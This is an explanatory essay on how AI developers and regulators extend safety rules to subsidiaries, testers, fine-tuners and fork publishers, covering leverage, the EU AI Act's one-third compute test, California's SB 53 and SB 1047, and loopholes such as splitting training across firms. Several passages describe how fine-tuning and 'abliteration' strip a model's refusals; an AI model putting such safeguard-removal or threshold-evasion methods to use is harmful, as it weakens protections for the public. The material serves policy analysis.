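# Binding AI affiliates, contractors, fine-tuners and forks to a central authority's safety rules

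## The parties, their ties to the centre, and what gives the centre leverage

A regulator, AI developer or corporate headquarters that sets safety rules for a model usually has only partial control over the people who work with that model. Subsidiaries build products on it, outside firms look for its faults, customers retrain it, and people with no tie to its maker post modified copies online. Any of them can undo one of the maker's safety measures. The maker has a different kind of leverage over each group, and almost none over some.

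Suppose a developer trains a language model and sets rules for its behaviour, such as refusing to help with weapons and referring patients who ask about drug doses to a clinician. A wholly owned subsidiary abroad builds a customer-service product on the model. A testing firm under contract tries to break its safeguards. A hospital pays to use the model over a network and trains it further on its own discharge letters, using tools the developer provides. The developer also publishes the model for download, and a stranger known only by a username alters a copy and posts the result. The developer can dismiss the subsidiary's directors, end the testing firm's contract and close the hospital's account, but it may never learn the stranger's name.

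The central authority, or the centre, sets the rules. Only the subsidiary is legally its affiliate, a term that covers companies under common control. The testing firm is a contractor. The hospital and the stranger are modifiers, since each changes a model that another organisation trained. The stranger's altered copy is a fork.

### What there is to alter

A model's weights are the billions of numbers that training adjusts and that hold what the model has learned. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and change it. A hosted model's weights stay on the servers of the developer or a cloud company, so the operator can log, filter or refuse any request. Users run open-weight models on their own hardware, and CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that developers have far less insight into how people use them. Justin Cappos,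 a cybersecurity professor at New York University, compared an open-weight model to a helper that people take home and use as they like.

*The regulation of fine-tuning*, by Hacker and Holweg, ranks the common methods of changing a model from light to deep. The lighter methods leave the model's weights unchanged. In the lightest, the customer only writes prompts, which may include standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation. The customer can also adjust settings such as "temperature", which makes the model's answers more or less random. In retrieval, the system looks up passages in the customer's own documents and gives them to the model with the question; the hospital could use it to keep answers in line with its current drug list. Custom assistants combine retrieval with elaborate prompts.

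Fine-tuning changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, or trains a small add-on that works alongside them. A hospital, for example, supplies sample inputs and the outputs it wants, and training adjusts the numbers until the model produces something close. Developers can also fine-tune on ratings of the model's answers, given by people or by another AI. Hacker and Holweg place distillation, in which a smaller model learns to imitate a larger one, among the most extensive modifications. Distillation needs only the larger model's outputs, so keeping the weights on a server does not prevent it. If a modification is extensive enough, EU law may treat whoever made it as the provider of a new model.

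A ranking by depth is a poor guide to danger, though. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) lists several further changes that happen mostly outside the model. A modifier can connect the model to a web browser, have it produce many candidate solutions and keep the best, or write a surrounding program, known as scaffolding, that lets it work through a long task as an agent. A model that can act on a hospital's computer systems can do harm that the same model, with the same weights, cannot do in a chat window. Hacker and Holweg conclude that the original developer and the customiser jointly produce a customised system's output. A central authority that looks only at the weights, or only at the prompts, will therefore see only part of what causes that output.

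### Who stands at the centre, and why it needs the others

Which body counts as the centre depends on whose rules are in question. For the subsidiary, it is the parent company. For the hospital, it is both the developer, whose terms of use the hospital accepted, and the health regulator, whose rules also bind the developer. The stranger may be bound by a licence attached to the download and by the criminal law of some country. These authorities overlap, and none has full power over all four parties.

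Developers let outsiders work on their models because they cannot do that work themselves, even though keeping everyone else out would be the simplest way to keep control. Williams and colleagues point out that original developers lack both the capacity and the sector knowledge to adapt a model to every use. The developer in the example has no discharge letters and no clinicians to say which summaries are wrong. Testing also needs outsiders. Before launching its model Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic had the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and several private organisations join its own teams in attacking the safeguards, for thousands of hours in total, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

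People with no ties to the centre also do work that the centre leaves undone. Many of the altered models they publish are conversions, which are compressed versions that run on ordinary computers. The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), a second-hand summary of a report by the model-sharing site Hugging Face, reports 28,531 such conversions of Qwen, the Chinese company Alibaba's model family, in one popular file format. Qwen's own team published 54 of them, so many people who run Qwen in that format probably rely on a file that somebody else prepared.

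The political scientists Kenneth Abbott, Philipp Genschel, Duncan Snidal and Bernhard Zangl named the resulting difficulty in *The Governor's Dilemma* (2020), a study of rule through intermediaries that extends well beyond technology. They use "governor" for anyone who pursues a goal through somebody else. A governor picks intermediaries for something it lacks, such as expertise, credibility, legitimacy or the capacity to operate on the ground. Those assets give the intermediary power, because the governor suffers if the intermediary withdraws its help or uses it badly. Tight control limits that power but also takes away the freedom that made the intermediary useful. The governor therefore risks losing control if it puts competence first, and risks a policy that fails through lack of competence if it doesn't.

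Abbott and colleagues regard power as a deeper problem between principals and agents than the one economists usually describe, which is that the agent exploits information its principal lacks. The two problems need different remedies. If the developer's only trouble with the hospital were that it cannot see what the hospital does, better logging would solve it. But the developer might know that the hospital's version has become unreliable on drug doses and still hesitate to switch the tool off, because the hospital is its showcase customer and has the only team that understands how the tool fits into the wards.

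The same authors sort indirect rule by two choices. A governor can grant authority to the intermediary or enlist authority that the intermediary already has; and it can keep the right to command or do without it. The four parties fit the scheme fairly well:

- The subsidiary works by delegation. Headquarters grants its powers and can take them back.
- The testing firm is closer to a trustee: the developer grants it access, but a tester that took orders about its findings would be worth little.
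- The hospital has its own authority over its patients and staff. By making access conditional the developer co-opts it.
- Toward the community of people who publish forks, a developer can at most orchestrate, by offering good tools and guidance and hoping that people take them up.

The theory fits the stranger less well, because Abbott and colleagues assume a governor that picks its intermediaries, and nobody picked the stranger. When a developer publishes its weights, it makes the trade between competence and control only once, on the day of release, for everyone who will later modify the model, whether careful or reckless. It can still adjust the hospital's terms each month.

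Poor information on both sides makes the trade worse. Williams and colleagues note that modifiers often know little about how the original developer built the model, so they may not notice that they have damaged a safeguard, while the developer cannot foresee every change that others will make. In the hospital's case, the party that knows the data best is also the one that knows least about how the model was trained.

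### Where leverage comes from

Seven sources of leverage recur in relations of this kind. The table gives a rough judgement of how far each reaches and what remains of it after someone outside the centre's control has copied the weights.

| Source of leverage | Who mostly holds it | Subsidiary | Testing contractor | Hospital (hosted fine-tuning) | Stranger with a fork | After someone copies the weights |
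|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership (votes, appointing directors) | Headquarters | Yes | No | No | No | Still binds the subsidiary; does nothing about the copy |
| Contract | Developer, headquarters | Yes | Yes | Yes | Weakly, through the download licence | Rights remain against people whom the centre can identify |
| Continued access | Developer, cloud company | Yes, if the model stays on the parent's servers | Yes | Yes | No | Lost |
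| Money (budgets, fees, prices) | Headquarters, developer | Yes | Yes | Partly, through prices and discounts | No | Lost over whoever runs the copy |
| Market access | Regulators, app stores, model-sharing sites | Yes | Little: it sells no model | Yes, where rules cover clinical software | Partly: a site can take the fork down | Remains for public offers; private use escapes |
| Legal penalty | Regulators, courts | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only if someone can identify the person within a court's reach | Remains, on the same condition |
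| Reputation | Anyone who can publish findings | Yes | Yes, strongly | Yes | Weakly, behind a username | Remains for parties with a name to lose |

Continued access gives the centre no leverage once weights get out, but it is the quickest of the seven sources of leverage to use. For example, on 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter forbidding it to give any foreign national access to two hosted models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, without US permission. The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's statement, and the company announced the same day that it was disabling both models for all its customers.

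Two centres were involved, with the government acting through Anthropic. The government had legal power over the company, and the company had a switch that, by its own account, reached hundreds of millions of people. Neither could have done it alone at that speed, because the government had no list of users and Anthropic, which thought the order was a mistake, would not have used the switch by choice. Anthropic said the bypass technique behind the order had turned up only minor, already known software flaws that other public models could also find.

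The order also affected more users than it targeted. It concerned foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, but the company concluded that it could comply only by cutting off everyone. A hospital in Ohio with an entirely American staff would have lost its tool that evening. Ghaffary and Eastland's *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* reports that the department eased some of the limits on Mythos on 26 June and lifted the rest at the end of the month, and that Anthropic said it would restore access from 1 July. By then the government had used its control over access to obtain commitments from the company. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had Anthropic's pledge to deter and address security risks proactively, and its agreement to work with the government on standards for future models.

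If Anthropic had published the weights of Fable 5 beforehand, the same letter would still have bound the company, but copies already on other people's machines would have kept running.

Ownership is the strongest tie in the table for controlling people, but a parent company's control over a model depends on what it gives the subsidiary. If the subsidiary uses the model through the parent's servers, the parent can cut off access in minutes. If the subsidiary holds its own copy of the weights, one careless or disloyal employee can leak them and create a public fork, and a majority shareholding will not let the parent get them back. The same applies to the testing contractor, whose work sometimes requires deeper access than any customer gets. For a central authority, the choice of who receives weights and who receives only access probably matters more than the legal form of the relationship.

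### Two ways to raise the risk

Williams and colleagues identify two ways a modifier can cause harm: making a model more capable, and weakening the safeguards on its existing capabilities.

Davidson and colleagues measured improvements made after the original training as "compute-equivalent gains", the factor by which a developer would have had to increase training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used in training) to reach the same benchmark score without the improvement. Most of the techniques they examined were equivalent to more than a fivefold increase, and many to more than a twentyfold one, while fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. As a hypothetical example, if a model cost $100 million to train, a modifier might spend under $1 million to get performance on one kind of task that would otherwise have required a $500 million training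 run. The gains apply to the tasks the benchmark covers and may not carry over to others. Even so, developers who test a model's safety before release are testing a weaker system than some modifiers will end up running.

Such gains can occur without bad intentions. For example, a security firm that trains a model to find flaws in its clients' software also trains it to find flaws in other people's software.

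People sometimes weaken a model's safeguards deliberately. One technique, "abliteration", removes a model's tendency to refuse requests, and CBS News found more than 8,000 models on Hugging Face by searching for "abliterated". But accidental weakening is more troubling for a central authority that deals mostly with honest partners. *Beyond Token-Level Guidance* (2026) summarises the main findings. Qi and colleagues showed that a few examples designed for the purpose can break a model's safety training, and that ordinary fine-tuning on popular, harmless datasets can also erode it. Other researchers have since found the same effect in several families of models, and in models adapted to biomedicine, finance and law.

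A later paper by Qi and colleagues offers a reason. Safety training seems to act mainly on the first few tokens, or word fragments, of an answer. A model that opens with an apology goes on to refuse, so one that has learned to open with the substance goes on to supply it. The hospital's discharge letters contain thousands of examples of getting straight to the point and none of declining. The problem is hard to spot by checking the data because nothing in the letters is harmful. According to *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026), as few as 100 harmless examples can severely damage a model's safety, and toxicity filters don't catch them.

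The damage is common but not certain. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) compared medically fine-tuned models with the general models they came from and found no significant overall safety benefit from the medical training. The UltraMedical models became consistently safer than their originals, while Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe became less safe. The result for MedGemma depended on the size of the model. The paper's likely explanation is that training on clinical questions rewards a model for following instructions, which may weaken its tendency to refuse. The UltraMedical results suggest that careful fine-tuning can avoid this loss. The hospital in the example cannot tell from its good intentions or from better clinical scores whether its own version has become less safe, so either the hospital or the developer has to test that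 version separately for safety.

There is strong evidence that modifiers can raise risk, but little evidence of how often they have done so in practice. Williams and colleagues (2025) found surprisingly few verifiable cases of harm. They suspected this was partly because it is hard to prove that a modification, rather than the original model or the user, caused the damage.

### How many modifiers there are

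The best counts come from Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models. In spring, Hugging Face (2026) reported 13 million users and more than 2 million public models. By August it had 2.96 million models, up from 2.43 million at the start of the year, according to The AI Wire's summary of the mid-year report. That is about 2,500 new models a day, a mix of original models, altered models and conversions.

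Counts of a single model family's derivatives vary with the definition. In March 2026, Hugging Face counted more than 113,000 derivatives of Qwen, or more than 200,000 models when it included every model tagged Qwen. Its August report, quoted by Constellation Research, lists 151,448 derivatives of Qwen and 82,506 of Google's models. *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* (Rai, 2026) gives Alibaba's own figure for that month as over 300,000. Hugging Face's lower number is safer to reason from because it covers one site and excludes models that only carry the tag.

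Even on that count, derivatives appear too quickly for a central authority to inspect each one. Between 180 and 210 new Qwen derivatives appeared on Hugging Face every day in the first seven months of 2026. Reviewing each for an hour would take 32 to 37 people working 40-hour weeks for this one family of models, and an hour is not enough for a serious safety test.

Williams and colleagues list individuals, academics, start-ups, multinationals and some people who mean harm among those who modify models. Over 30% of the 500 largest US companies have verified accounts on Hugging Face, but developers with no affiliation accounted for 39% of downloads in 2025, up from 17% before 2022, while industry's share of development fell from around 70% to 37%. Rules written for organisations with compliance departments will therefore miss a large part of their audience. Modifiers of hosted models leave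 fewer public traces. Microsoft's service for using and adapting OpenAI's models grew from about 1,000 client organisations to 18,000 during 2023, but that figure is now three years old and includes clients who used the models without adapting them.

Many modifiers work on a model that someone else has already modified. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) reconstructed family trees from 1.86 million models on Hugging Face. One tree starts from IBM's language model Granite 3.1, which had eighteen direct descendants, five of them fine-tuned versions and thirteen compressed ones. Only two, both fine-tuned, had descendants of their own, but through them the family had grown to 146 derivatives over five generations. IBM could have written to the publishers of all eighteen and still had no direct contact with the makers of most of the tree. *Economies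 of Open Intelligence* (Longpre and colleagues, 2025) found that 7% of all model downloads go to models at least two rounds of modification away from their origin.

Laufer and colleagues found that as models are derived from one another, their licences drift from restrictive terms toward permissive ones, sometimes contrary to the parent model's licence. Model descriptions also get shorter and more often come from a template, and a third of the models had no description at all. A safety rule stated only in the licence and documentation is therefore likely to weaken or disappear within a few generations.

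A small share of published models gets nearly all the downloads, so a central authority could start by monitoring the most popular ones. According to The AI Wire's summary, 1.5% of Hugging Face's models, or about 44,000, account for 99.2% of all downloads, while 85.6% have had fewer than 200 downloads each. Monitoring the top few thousand would cover most of what ordinary users run, and so most of the accidental harm that badly fine-tuned models might do them. Popularity is a much weaker guide to deliberate misuse, because a malicious user needs to download a model only once.

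## Deciding when a fine-tuner or fork becomes responsible for its own model

No regulator could supervise everyone who modifies a model as closely as it supervises the original developers. But exempting all modifiers would let anyone avoid a developer's duties by starting from somebody else's model. Lawmakers have mostly used the amount of training compute to decide which modifiers take on those duties. This test is easy to apply, but the compute a modifier used is a poor guide to how much the model's safety changed.

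### The EU's one-third test

The EU's AI Act places duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose AI model, whoever develops the model, or has it developed, and puts it on the EU market under their own name. The legislators recognised that people can fine-tune one model into another but did not specify when the fine-tuner becomes a provider. The European Commission, which alone enforces this part of the Act, addressed this question in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025).

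The Commission sorts models by training compute, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). It generally treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can produce language, or turn text into images or video. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses "systemic risk", meaning it could do damage across the whole EU market, and gives its provider much heavier duties. The test for someone who modifies a model has four steps.

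1. Establish who made the change. Work by the original provider, or by someone acting for it, never creates a new provider.
2. Ask whether the change was significant. A separate modifier becomes the provider of the modified model only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk.
3. Compare compute. The Commission's indicator of a significant change is a modification that used more than a third of the original model's training compute.
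4. If the modifier can neither find out nor estimate the original figure, use a substitute. For a model with systemic risk this is a third of 10²⁵, or about 3.3×10²⁴ FLOP. For any other model it is a third of 10²³, or about 3.3×10²² FLOP.

It is unclear whether a modifier can become a provider while staying under the one-third compute threshold. The guidelines describe the figure as indicative and call for case-by-case assessment. The law firm Orrick concludes in *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) that other criteria could also trigger the change of status. On that view, someone who removes the refusals from a leading model with an afternoon of computing has significantly changed its systemic risk and should be responsible for the modified model. However, the European Commission's Q&A page mentions only the compute criterion and describes cases that meet it as exceptional. Neither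 the guidelines nor the Q&A page is binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

A modifier that becomes a provider of an ordinary general-purpose model has limited duties. It must document what it changed, adopt a copyright policy for the data it added and publish a summary of that data. If it is based outside the EU, it must also appoint a representative there. If it releases the model free of charge under an open-source licence, it does not have to provide the documentation or appoint a representative, but it still needs the copyright policy and the data summary.

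If the original model carried systemic risk, however, the European Commission presumes that the modified version does too. The modifier must notify the Commission within two weeks, test the model (including by attacking it), assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights from theft. An open licence does not remove any of these duties.

These duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not punish breaches for the first year. Since 2 August 2026 it can evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* describes enforcement that starts with technical discussions and uses formal powers only if those fail.

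The one-third test seems not to have changed in 2026. Mayer Brown (2026), a law firm, lists guidelines on general-purpose AI dated 18 July 2026, which would suggest a new version. The year is probably a mistake, because the day and month match the 2025 guidelines and the European Commission's page still offered the 2025 text in late August 2026. The Commission has promised to revise the guidelines when experience or technology requires it.

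### A worked example

For a large language model of the usual design, the guidelines give a simple approximation:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the model's weights. The factor of six comes from the operations each parameter requires per training token, about two to process the token and about four to calculate how to adjust the parameter.

Suppose the developer in the running example trained a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. That took 6 × (4×10¹¹) × (1.5×10¹³) = 3.6×10²⁵ FLOP, which puts the model in the systemic-risk class. The threshold for the hospital is a third of the original training compute, or 1.2×10²⁵ FLOP. The hospital fine-tunes the model with one pass over 50 million tokens, roughly 75,000 discharge letters of 500 words each. This takes 6 × (4×10¹¹) × (5×10⁷) = 1.2×10²⁰ FLOP, a hundred-thousandth of the threshold.

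| Quantity | FLOP | Tokens needed to reach it with this model |
|---|---|---|
| California's line for a "frontier" model | 10²⁶ | 42 trillion |
| Original training | 3.6×10²⁵ | 15 trillion |
| EU threshold for a modifier | 1.2×10²⁵ | 5 trillion |
| EU substitute, if the original compute is unknowable | 3.3×10²⁴ | 1.4 trillion |
| The hospital's fine-tuning | 1.2×10²⁰ | 50 million |

The parameter count is the same in both calculations and cancels out, so for ordinary fine-tuning the one-third test depends on whether the modifier trained on more than a third as many tokens as the original developer. The European Commission chose a relative threshold partly because training a large model on a given dataset takes more compute than training a small one, and a fixed limit would have treated the two differently. The hospital would need 7.5 billion discharge letters to exceed the threshold.

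The guidelines also show how to estimate compute from hardware, by multiplying the number of chips, the time they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed used. Under the Commission's assumptions for Nvidia's H100 chip (989 trillion operations a second at half utilisation), the threshold comes to about 6.7 million chip-hours, and the hospital's job to about 67 chip-hours.

Fine-tuning can do harm even when it uses far less compute than the threshold. If 100 harmless examples were enough to damage a model of this size, as in the research described earlier, training on that many discharge letters would take about 1.6×10¹⁷ FLOP, roughly one 75-millionth of the threshold. Other modifications use little or no training compute. Abliteration, which removes refusals, edits the weights with next to no training, and connecting the model to a document store or a hospital's computer systems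 requires none. Hacker and Holweg point out that retrieval, filters and standing instructions bear no relation to a compute threshold.

A modifier who knows the original compute may use up to 1.2×10²⁵ FLOP without becoming responsible for the model, while one who cannot find it out is held to the substitute limit of 3.3×10²⁴. For any model above the systemic-risk line, a third of the true figure is at least as high as the substitute, so a modifier gains nothing by staying ignorant. Estimates need only be accurate to within 30%, which leaves a grey zone around the threshold, though hardly any modifiers are near it. The Commission expects few modifications to meet the criterion at present and describes it as mainly forward-looking.

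The rationale for the threshold is that a modifier who uses that much compute has probably added a lot of new data, which others may need to know about, and has changed the model in ways the original provider could not have foreseen when it assessed systemic risk. That is a good reason to treat a company that adds 5 trillion tokens as a developer, but the amount of compute is a poor guide to whether the hospital's version still declines to give a dangerous dose.

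### Work done for the developer, and models kept out of Europe

The first step of the EU test can settle a case without a FLOP count. The Commission considers a model's life to begin with its large initial training run, and it counts everything the provider later does to the model, or has others do on its behalf, as part of the same model. If a developer pays a contractor to fine-tune its model, the developer therefore remains the provider, however much compute the contractor uses. The same applies to a subsidiary working on its parent's instructions.

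The European Commission treats every version that one provider derives from one initial training run as a single model. In its answers to common questions, it explains that developers constantly make small changes and sometimes release heavily retrained versions under new names, and that it could not find a good boundary between a version and a new model. Models that reached the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, and a version released today can share that grace period if the same provider derived it from the same run as one of those models.

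It is less clear who modifies a hosted model. The hospital supplies the letters and chooses the settings, but the developer holds the weights and trains the model on its own servers. In a footnote, the European Commission says control over the weights may be important in deciding whether the provider or the customer made the change, and gives fine-tuning over a network as its example. The hospital's version might then count as the developer's own model, however much compute the training used. If the hospital had downloaded the weights and run the same training on its own computers, it would have been the modifier.

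An unaffiliated person who posts a fork may escape the Act's obligations for another reason. Under the Act, a model reaches the market when someone supplies it "in the course of a commercial activity", even free of charge. That covers a company giving away a model to win customers, but may well not cover a hobbyist acting alone, however capable the fork is.

Responsibility can also depend on where a model is offered, and sometimes falls on a firm that has not modified it. Suppose an American developer releases a model outside the EU, and a Dutch company builds it into a chatbot for European customers. The Commission normally treats the American developer as the model's provider, because the chatbot has brought its model to the EU market. But if the developer has clearly and unequivocally excluded the EU, including use of the model in other companies' products there, the Dutch company becomes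 the provider.

One sentence in a licence can leave the Dutch company with more responsibility than a modifier who crosses the one-third line with a multimillion-dollar fine-tuning run. The guidelines limit a modifier's documentation to the modification, but the Dutch company has made none, so it seems to owe documentation for a training run it took no part in. If training the model took 3.6×10²⁵ FLOP, the company would owe the systemic-risk duties as well. It would probably also be in breach of the developer's terms.

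The guidelines do not specify who is responsible for a modified model when the modifier stays below the threshold. Orrick interprets this as leaving the original provider responsible, probably except where the modifier releases the model under its own name. Hacker and Holweg also think branding should count. In their view, a firm called Prompt Company would become a provider if it offered "PromptCompany-GPT", but not if it used the invented name "UnicornGPT". Orrick's default is hard to carry out because the Act does not require modifiers to tell the original provider anything.

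The hospital could still have duties under a separate part of the Act, which covers finished AI systems rather than the models inside them. A clinical tool may count as a high-risk system regardless of how much compute went into its model. A 2026 amendment postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 for sensitive uses such as recruitment and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act News*.

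### California's fixed numbers

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, sets a fixed compute threshold. The text that Counsel Stack reproduces defines a "frontier model" as a broadly capable model trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, counting both the original training run and any later fine-tuning or other material modification that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". The model in the worked example would need another 6.4×10²⁵ FLOP, 1.8 times its original training compute, to become a frontier model.

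Later modifications count towards whether a model is a frontier model, but the duties fall on a "frontier developer", which is defined more narrowly. The term covers a person who has trained, or begun to train, a frontier model and who "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power on it to meet the threshold. If a start-up uses 10²¹ FLOP to fine-tune an open-weight model whose maker used 1.2×10²⁶, the result is a frontier model because its total training compute exceeds 10²⁶ FLOP. But the start-up itself used only a hundred-thousandth of the threshold, so on the most natural reading it is not a frontier developer.

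A state lawyer could argue instead that the whole 1.2×10²⁶ counts toward the start-up's total, because the statute's definition of a frontier developer refers back to the technical specifications for a frontier model, and those count the original run. A court would probably reject this argument, since it would make anyone who fine-tuned a very large open-weight model for an hour a frontier developer and leave the words "the person has used" with almost no effect. Even if the argument succeeded, the heaviest duties apply only to developers whose revenue, together with that of companies under common control, exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

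SB 53 leaves most of the responsibility with the original developer. "Deploying" a model includes making it available for others to modify, and the law's definition of catastrophic risk covers foreseeable harm that the developer's deployment materially contributes to. A developer that publishes weights would struggle to argue that it could not have foreseen strangers fine-tuning the model.

An earlier California bill, SB 1047, had explicit rules for people who modified a model. It covered models that took more than 10²⁶ FLOP and over $100 million to train. Anyone who fine-tuned such a model with at least 3×10²⁵ FLOP, at a cost above $10 million, would have been the developer of a new covered model. Lighter fine-tuning would have produced a "covered model derivative", a category that also included unmodified copies and copies combined with other software. The original developer would have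 had to take reasonable care that neither its model nor the derivatives posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties.

For a model trained with just over 10²⁶ FLOP, SB 1047's fine-tuning limit came to about 30% of the original compute, close to the figure the EU later chose. The main difference is that SB 1047 expressly kept the original developer responsible for modifications below the limit, whereas the Commission has left this to be inferred. Developers of open-weight models objected that they would have to answer for people they could neither identify nor stop. Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, arguing among other things that rules based on a model's size and cost could give the public a false sense of security while smaller specialised models became just as dangerous. The same criticism applies to SB 53, although its duties are lighter.

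### Adding a judgement of risk

Hacker and Holweg weigh two simple policies before proposing their own. Under the first, a regulator would presume that any fine-tuning is substantial until thorough testing shows the model's risks are materially unchanged. This follows the logic of the AI Act most closely, because even a little fine-tuning can alter a model's behaviour in unexpected ways, but many modifiers could not do the testing. The second policy would use only a compute threshold, which they consider clear but likely to miss small changes with large effects.

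One proposal combines a compute threshold with "consequence scanning", a structured review of what could go wrong because of the modification. A modifier becomes a provider if it crosses the one-third compute threshold or if the scan reveals major new risks, though strong contrary evidence can rebut either finding. The scan borrows from failure mode and effects analysis, an engineering method in which a team lists the ways a product might fail and ranks them by severity, frequency and difficulty of detection. At the hospital, a pharmacist and an engineer might spend an afternoon on the scan. They would rank a wrong dose in a summary high on severity and, if it looked plausible, on difficulty of detection too.

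In their examples, the combined test separates cases that a compute threshold would treat alike. Connecting a model to an ordinary company archive would not make the company a provider, but connecting it to the files of a nuclear oversight agency probably would. Fine-tuning on well-curated industrial data generally would not make the company a provider either. Fine-tuning on hate speech would, as would fine-tuning on news reports that lead the model to accuse a real person of a crime.

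Hacker and Holweg deliberately leave some serious dangers outside the test. In their example, a maintenance assistant draws on outdated machine manuals and a worker gets hurt as a result. They would leave this case to ordinary liability law rather than treat the assistant's builder as a model provider, because the fault lies in the choice of documents and the safety tests the Act prescribes for models would probably miss it. They also separate two levels of responsibility, so that a modifier takes on the heavy systemic-risk duties only if the changed behaviour bears on systemic risk.

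The hybrid test is better targeted than a bare threshold, but it could miss cases like the hospital's. Consequence scanning takes little effort because a team can do it largely on paper, by considering the data and the intended use. The discharge letters could easily pass such a scan even if fine-tuning on them weakened the model's refusals, which only a test of the finished model would reveal. Hacker and Holweg know that small fine-tuning jobs can have such effects, and they insist on a "technically informed" scan. If that means running safety tests before and after each modification, their proposal is close to the first policy and requires much of the same work.

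The modifier would also be judging whether it counts as a provider. Companies have a strong incentive to avoid that status, as the same authors observe, and a scan that finds no major risk lets them avoid it. A regulator can check a compute figure against chip invoices, but would find it harder to prove that an engineer who rated a danger as a four should have rated it as a seven.

Given the number of modifiers, Williams and colleagues ask which ones a regulator could justify regulating. They would limit any direct duties to modifiers who are likely to raise risk to an unacceptable level and can still do so despite the original developer's precautions. They exclude people who use a model without altering it. They note that modifications may be more dangerous when the original model is highly capable or its weights are public, and a regulator could use both factors as a first filter. The modifiers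 it selected might have to test for new dangerous capabilities or report incidents.

By these criteria the hospital would probably be exempt as long as the developer screens its training data and tests the result, since it then has little power to make the model dangerous. A team that downloads the weights of an equally capable model and trains it to find software flaws would be a natural candidate for regulation. The approach focuses on the most dangerous modifications, but it suits regulators better than modifiers. "Unacceptable" has no numerical threshold, so a modifier could not work out its own status as it can with the EU formula. Williams and colleagues seem to accept this, since they recommend that governments start with voluntary guidance and rules for original developers, and keep direct regulation of modifiers in reserve.

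The value of certainty about who counts as a provider depends on what provider status would require. For an ordinary model, the EU rules require documents about the modification and its data, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act* describes as manageable. Those documents would not restore any refusals lost in fine-tuning, so widening the definition to cover thousands of small fine-tuners would add paperwork but little safety. For a systemic-risk model, a hospital that became a provider would have to run the kind of safety programme that a frontier developer runs. The one-third threshold is a defensible way to decide who owes that full set of duties, but a bad way to decide who should check that a modified model is still safe. The EU currently has no lighter duty for modifiers like the hospital.

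### Splitting the work

All of these tests look at one modifier at a time, so several modifiers working in sequence could avoid them. If three separate companies fine-tune the 3.6×10²⁵ FLOP model one after another, each using 30% of the original compute, together they add 3.2×10²⁵ FLOP. That is nearly as much as the first training run, but none of the companies crosses the EU threshold.

The gap may be wider still, because the guidelines do not define the "original model" in a chain of modifications. If each company may count the previous company's version as its original, the permitted amount grows at each step, and each company can multiply the total training by almost 4/3. The model could then have up to 2.4 times its original training after three steps and 4.2 times after five, the depth of the Granite family tree described earlier. Orrick adds that the guidelines do not specify whether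 repeated modifications by a single company add up, and advises companies to keep a running total.

The Commission's consultation draft of April 2025 contained a partial remedy. According to Hacker and Holweg, a modifier would also have become the provider of a systemic-risk model if its compute and the original model's together crossed 10²⁵ FLOP for the first time. They approved of this as a guard against splitting, but the final rules on modifiers contain no such clause. If a developer trains a model with 9×10²⁴ FLOP, just under the systemic-risk line, and another company adds 2×10²⁴, the total is 1.1×10²⁵. The second company does not become a provider, because it used only 22% of the original compute, and nobody has to treat the model as a systemic risk unless the Commission steps in.

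If the second company had added 3.1×10²⁴ FLOP instead, it would have passed one third of the original model's training compute and become a provider. The European Commission includes the compute used to train reused weights in the total for a provider's model, so the company would have gone from having no duties to having all the duties that apply to models with systemic risk. This gives the company a reason to stop at 2.9×10²⁴ FLOP and have a partner do the rest of the training.

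Distillation is another way to stay below a compute threshold. When a company trains a small model on a large one's answers, the Commission counts the compute used for that training and, if the answers are not public, for generating them, but not the compute that went into the large model. Hacker and Holweg argue that a model distilled from one above a threshold should be presumed to have the same capabilities unless there is evidence that it lacks them.

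EU law has some defence against deliberate splitting. If one company directs the other two, they are working on its behalf, and the Commission can attribute all the compute to it. In a consortium, the coordinator is usually the provider. But someone has to prove the coordination, and in most public model families there isn't any, because each modifier just builds on the previous one's model.

SB 53 has a similar gap. If one company trains a model with 6×10²⁵ FLOP and its sister company adds 6×10²⁵ more, the finished model counts as a frontier model at 1.2×10²⁶ FLOP, yet neither company has itself used 10²⁶. The statute pools the revenue of companies under common control, but its definition of a frontier developer contains no such provision for compute. A court might disregard the split between sister companies because it is so blatant, but it would have less reason to do so for two firms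 linked only by a supply agreement.

Splitting fine-tuning among companies would have achieved less under SB 1047. If three companies had each spent less than $10 million on it, the original developer would still have owed reasonable care for all three derivatives. However, the rules on derivatives applied only if the starting model was itself covered. A group that kept its first training run slightly under 10²⁶ FLOP could apparently have built on that model in stages without starting from a covered model.

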